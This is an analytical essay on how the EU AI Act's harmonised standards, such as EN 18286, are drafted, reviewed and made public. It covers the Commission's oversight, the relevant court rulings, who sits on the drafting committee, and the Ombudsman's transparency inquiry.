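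The draft also describes quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, so it relies on the Act's own open wording. It defines effectiveness as the extent to which a company carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. Under this definition, if a firm plans to catch 60% of defaulters and catches 62%, its quality system has been effective, whether or not 60% was a reasonable target.

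An annex describes how to consult interested parties about fundamental rights and how to estimate the impact on affected persons. This could be valuable, since few lenders consult rejected applicants about a model. But the annex is "informative", which in standards means it offers guidance without adding requirements.

The drafters were following Article 17, which itself asks for policies and procedures. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the European consumer organisation ANEC, which took part in the drafting, welcomes the standard for turning legal requirements into processes that people can verify. An auditor could use the standard to check whether the firm has a procedure for setting pass marks, and who approved those marks and when.

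The other standards should go further, at least if the Commission applies its own checklist. It uses this list of criteria to decide whether a standard is fit for citation:

- the text must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices;
- tests must be reproducible and must demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way;
- requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, and not the competence or resources of the company.

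The last criterion fits EN 18286 poorly because the draft has clauses titled "Resources" and "Competence", which a standard for Article 17 could hardly leave out.

The first criterion is harder to satisfy. A standard on accuracy that told providers to "choose an appropriate metric" would leave much room for arbitrary choices. The drafts' titles suggest something more definite. The title of the draft on bias includes "concepts, measures and requirements", and the title of the one on computer vision mentions evaluation methods.

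With shared measures of that kind, a bank could more easily compare two firms' credit models than it can today. The firms would probably still set their own limits, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect them to do for accuracy.

Providers will also need help combining about ten documents. JTC 21 is preparing an overview for this purpose, but StandICT.eu's *prCEN/CLC/TR 18347 Overview and architecture of standards* states that the overview will contain no requirements or guidance and will not lead to a presumption of conformity.

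### What the Commission offers in the meantime

The Commission could write common specifications itself if the standards are late, but in February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to. It would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate, and until then it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It prefers standards because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society.

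Guidance is quicker to write than common specifications, but following it creates no presumption of conformity. Relying on guidance also leaves common specifications unused, although they are the only instrument with which a public body could itself set detailed rules for a use such as credit scoring, as the EU did for HIV tests.

The Commission's guidelines on classification do not specify how accurate or interpretable the scoring firm's model has to be. The Act originally required them by 2 February 2026, but they were still in draft in June, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

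### When a standard becomes part of the law

Private organisations write harmonised standards, and for a long time it was unclear whether courts should treat them as law. The Court of Justice answered that question in 2016 in James Elliott Construction (C-613/14), a dispute about crushed stone. A building company had sued its stone supplier after the floors and ceilings of a youth centre it built in Dublin cracked. The stone under the building contained pyrite, which can make stone swell. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard for such stone.

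The Court said that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because the standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal. It relied partly on the Commission's control over the process. The Commission requests the standard, subjects the drafting to "detailed monitoring" and checks the result before publication. By the same logic, a German court deciding whether the scoring firm followed EN 18286 could now ask the Court of Justice what one of the standard's clauses means.

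If standards are law, people should be able to read them, but CEN and CENELEC hold the copyright and their members sell copies. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission (C-588/21 P), finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because citizens need access to the law that binds or protects them.

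The Commission accepts that it must now disclose standards that form part of EU law. An applicant who suspects that the scoring firm manages its models carelessly can therefore ask for EN 18286, although shops such as iTeh still sell it. The ruling gives people access to the text, but CEN and CENELEC continue to restrict how others may reproduce and distribute it.

The Commission says the ruling does not apply to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because a standard has no legal effect before it is cited. It also says it has to refuse access to preparatory documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes, however, that the Court took no position on whether an overriding public interest might also justify access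 to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

The Commission's argument follows the Court's reasoning on finished standards, but it unfortunately gives the public a right to read the rule only when it is too late to influence it. The enquiry partly makes up for this, since anyone can comment on a draft through a national standards body. But commenters see only the proposed text, not the alternatives the committee rejected or who argued against them.

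### How closely the Commission checks

The James Elliott judgment made the quality of the Commission's monitoring a legal matter as well as a practical one. Seven Commission officials are registered observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They attend meetings and explain the law to the drafters, but they have no vote and do not write the text. CEN and CENELEC must also report to the Commission every six months, including on how they have involved small companies and civil society.

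The Commission relies on outside consultants to check the final text of many other standards, but for AI it has decided to use its own staff, with help from its research centre. Their record so far suggests they are willing to object, since they found fault with the drafts in February 2025 and turned down ISO/IEC 42001. Their early involvement also lets them catch problems before a draft is finished. But officials from the same unit advise the drafters and then help judge the result, which makes it harder for them to reject a text they have watched over for years.

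A more serious limit is that the Commission says it checks whether a standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law, but has no power to interfere with the technical content beyond that. This works if the law is specific, as it is about small parts of toys. But suppose a standard on credit scoring accepted up to five wrongful refusals for each defaulter caught. The Commission would have to decide whether five was compatible with an "appropriate" level of accuracy, a word that would probably also allow three or eight. The legal review could exclude an extreme figure, but the committee that wrote the standard would in effect have chosen the number.

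After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object that it does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission, which approved the standard in the first place, then has the final say on whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

| Stage | Who decides | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | The text of the request |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21 | Work programme, website and newsletter, but no minutes or working documents |
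| Enquiry | Members of CEN and CENELEC, the national standards bodies | The draft, with a chance to comment |
| Review and citation | Commission | The decision to cite the standard |
| Objection after citation | Commission, if Parliament or a member state objects | The standard itself, on request |

### Who sits on the committee

If the committee makes such choices, its membership matters. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. The Commission responded by citing a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. According to its results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts.

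Both could be right, depending on how one counts consultants. Suppose that of 100 experts, 48 work for companies, 22 are self-employed consultants, 12 are academics, 10 come from public authorities and 8 from civil society. If the consultants count as independent, 52% of the experts come from outside industry. If those who work for technology companies count as industry, its share could be as high as 70%. The Observatory wants consultants to declare their clients, and those declarations would show which description is more accurate.

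At present outsiders can't check either claim. The Commission holds no official statistics on the matter. The committee's online list shows which national body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. The questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login. Under a code of conduct, participants need prior consent to reveal who said what or who the speaker works for. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is meant to keep the public informed, has to refer readers to their national standards bodies for details of any project.

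A headcount would not measure influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on standards for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in all the working groups. The environmental organisation ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance. The EU gives these four organisations about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, which covers many subjects besides AI. The Commission's evaluation found that they still struggle with the length and cost of the process and a shortage of relevant skills.

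The balance looks less favourable for the rejected applicant. Small Business Standards has one of the most influential posts, but many small companies provide AI systems and share the scoring firm's interest in lighter duties. ANEC represents borrowers along with all other consumers. Groups such as Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, can raise discrimination in lending, but they also have to cover every other use of AI.

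The Commission defends industry's central role by saying that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good reason to include engineers from credit-scoring firms when the committee defines a default or decides how to test for missing income data, but a weaker reason to let them outnumber others when it decides which errors matter most.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

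In January 2025 the Commission told the Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. The European Ombudsman found this difficult to reconcile with recent case law in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened inquiry 1974/2025/MIK in September 2025. She pointed out that CEN and CENELEC had to make not only technical choices but also "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. The Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, not private organisations, so she addressed her 13 questions to the Commission.

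The Commission replied that the Observatory had quoted it incompletely, and accepted a central role before, during and after the drafting. The Observatory wanted rules similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission would not go that far. It said such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems from JTC 21.

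That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but a much weaker one to disclosing them, because the committee could publish each expert's employer and main clients without excluding anyone. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Disclosing who wrote a standard seems unlikely to reduce sales, though publishing complete drafts for free could. Privacy is a better reason for caution about naming experts, but a table showing how many work for companies, consultancies and public bodies would not identify anybody.

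The Observatory had also asked the Commission, under the EU's law on access to documents, for the experts' affiliations and for one working group's agendas and minutes. The Commission said it did not hold them, though several of its officials can log in to the platform where the committee keeps its documents. Whether an institution legally "holds" a document that its staff can open on someone else's system could decide many future requests. In April 2026 the Ombudsman asked for a meeting to discuss how the Commission would handle such requests and whether it had legal means to demand more openness.

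The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration, according to the case details published with the European Commission's (2026) reply. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) nevertheless called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent. An institution can follow the existing rules correctly even if those rules give the public too little information.

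The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act, but the Commission could ask for a breakdown by employer of who takes part in the AI work, and publish it. It already requires reports on participation every six months. The standards bodies might resist, because they can refuse a request for standards, but they also depend partly on EU funding.

In December 2025, KAN (2025), a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, welcomed several changes that the Commission was considering for standard-setting in general. These included a minimum level of participation and stronger voting rights for affected groups, and more openness about everyone involved. Stronger voting rights would change the most, because consumer organisations can currently comment on flaws in a draft, but the national standards bodies vote on it.
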